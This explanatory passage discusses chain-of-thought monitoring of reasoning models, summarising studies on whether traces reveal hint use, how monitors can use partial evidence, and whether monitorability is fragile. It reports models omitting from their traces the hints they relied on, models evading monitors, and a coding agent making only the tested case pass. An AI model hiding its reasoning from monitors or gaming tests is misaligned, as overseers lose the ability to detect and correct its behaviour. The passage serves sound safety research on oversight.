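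In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and R1's in about 39%.

These traces could be valid and still leave out what the monitor wants to know. Suppose a note beside (3 + 4) × 5 gives the answer as 35, and the model copies it after writing "3 + 4 = 7. 7 × 5 = 35." A program that checks the steps will find no errors, but the trace doesn't show that the model used the note. A trace can also be incomplete or full of errors and still give a monitor the warning it needs, as when a coding agent writes that the tests check only one case and that it will make just that case work.

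A monitor can therefore use partial evidence, as long as it doesn't treat a trace that reveals no bad behaviour as proof that there was none. Suppose a model relies on a hint in 10% of its answers, mentions it in a quarter of those cases, and never mentions a hint it didn't use. A mention then proves that the model relied on the hint, but the absence of one lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7.7%.

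Reading many traces helps reveal whether a model relies on hints. If a model relied on a hint in ten answers and each trace had a one-in-four chance of mentioning it, at least one trace would mention it 94% of the time. This assumes the omissions are independent, which they may not be, because whatever leads a model to omit a hint once could lead it to do so every time.

Models could easily use the hints in Chen, Benton and colleagues' experiment without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that harder tasks are different. They distinguish traces that justify an answer from traces that carry out the computation behind it. When a task required written steps, models were much less able to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

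This fits the theory of extra tokens, but the IBM symbols show that training can produce useful traces that people can't read. The theory also offers no protection when the harmful part of a task is simple enough for the model to work out in a single pass. Similarly, if the model commits to an answer early, the text that follows may reveal little about why it chose that answer.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues accept that traces give an incomplete view but recommend monitoring them alongside other safety measures. They call the opportunity to monitor traces "fragile" because changes in training or model design could remove it. They ask developers to measure how well monitoring works and to consider the results when training and releasing models.

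Kambhampati and colleagues see this appeal as a sign that even supporters of monitoring doubt the link between traces and answers. They advise against relying on traces for safety until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to internal computations, and they prefer outside checks of the model's solutions and decisions. Such checks work well for a proof or a route through a maze, but they are less useful when nobody can specify in advance what a good decision looks like, or when an agent reaches an acceptable result by forbidden means.

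A monitor also needs less from traces than Kambhampati and colleagues ask for. Traces are useful if they reliably help it distinguish good behaviour from bad in cases where researchers know the truth, whether or not they describe the whole computation. They may stop helping when the model or its training changes, so researchers have to keep testing them.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. The researchers found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning had not substantially reduced monitorability in the models they tested. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI's chief scientist is right that the opaque serial depth of its frontier models has grown little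 since GPT-4, a much deeper network is unlikely to be the main reason. A change in what a model writes can make it harder to monitor, even if the model has not gained much capacity for hidden serial computation.
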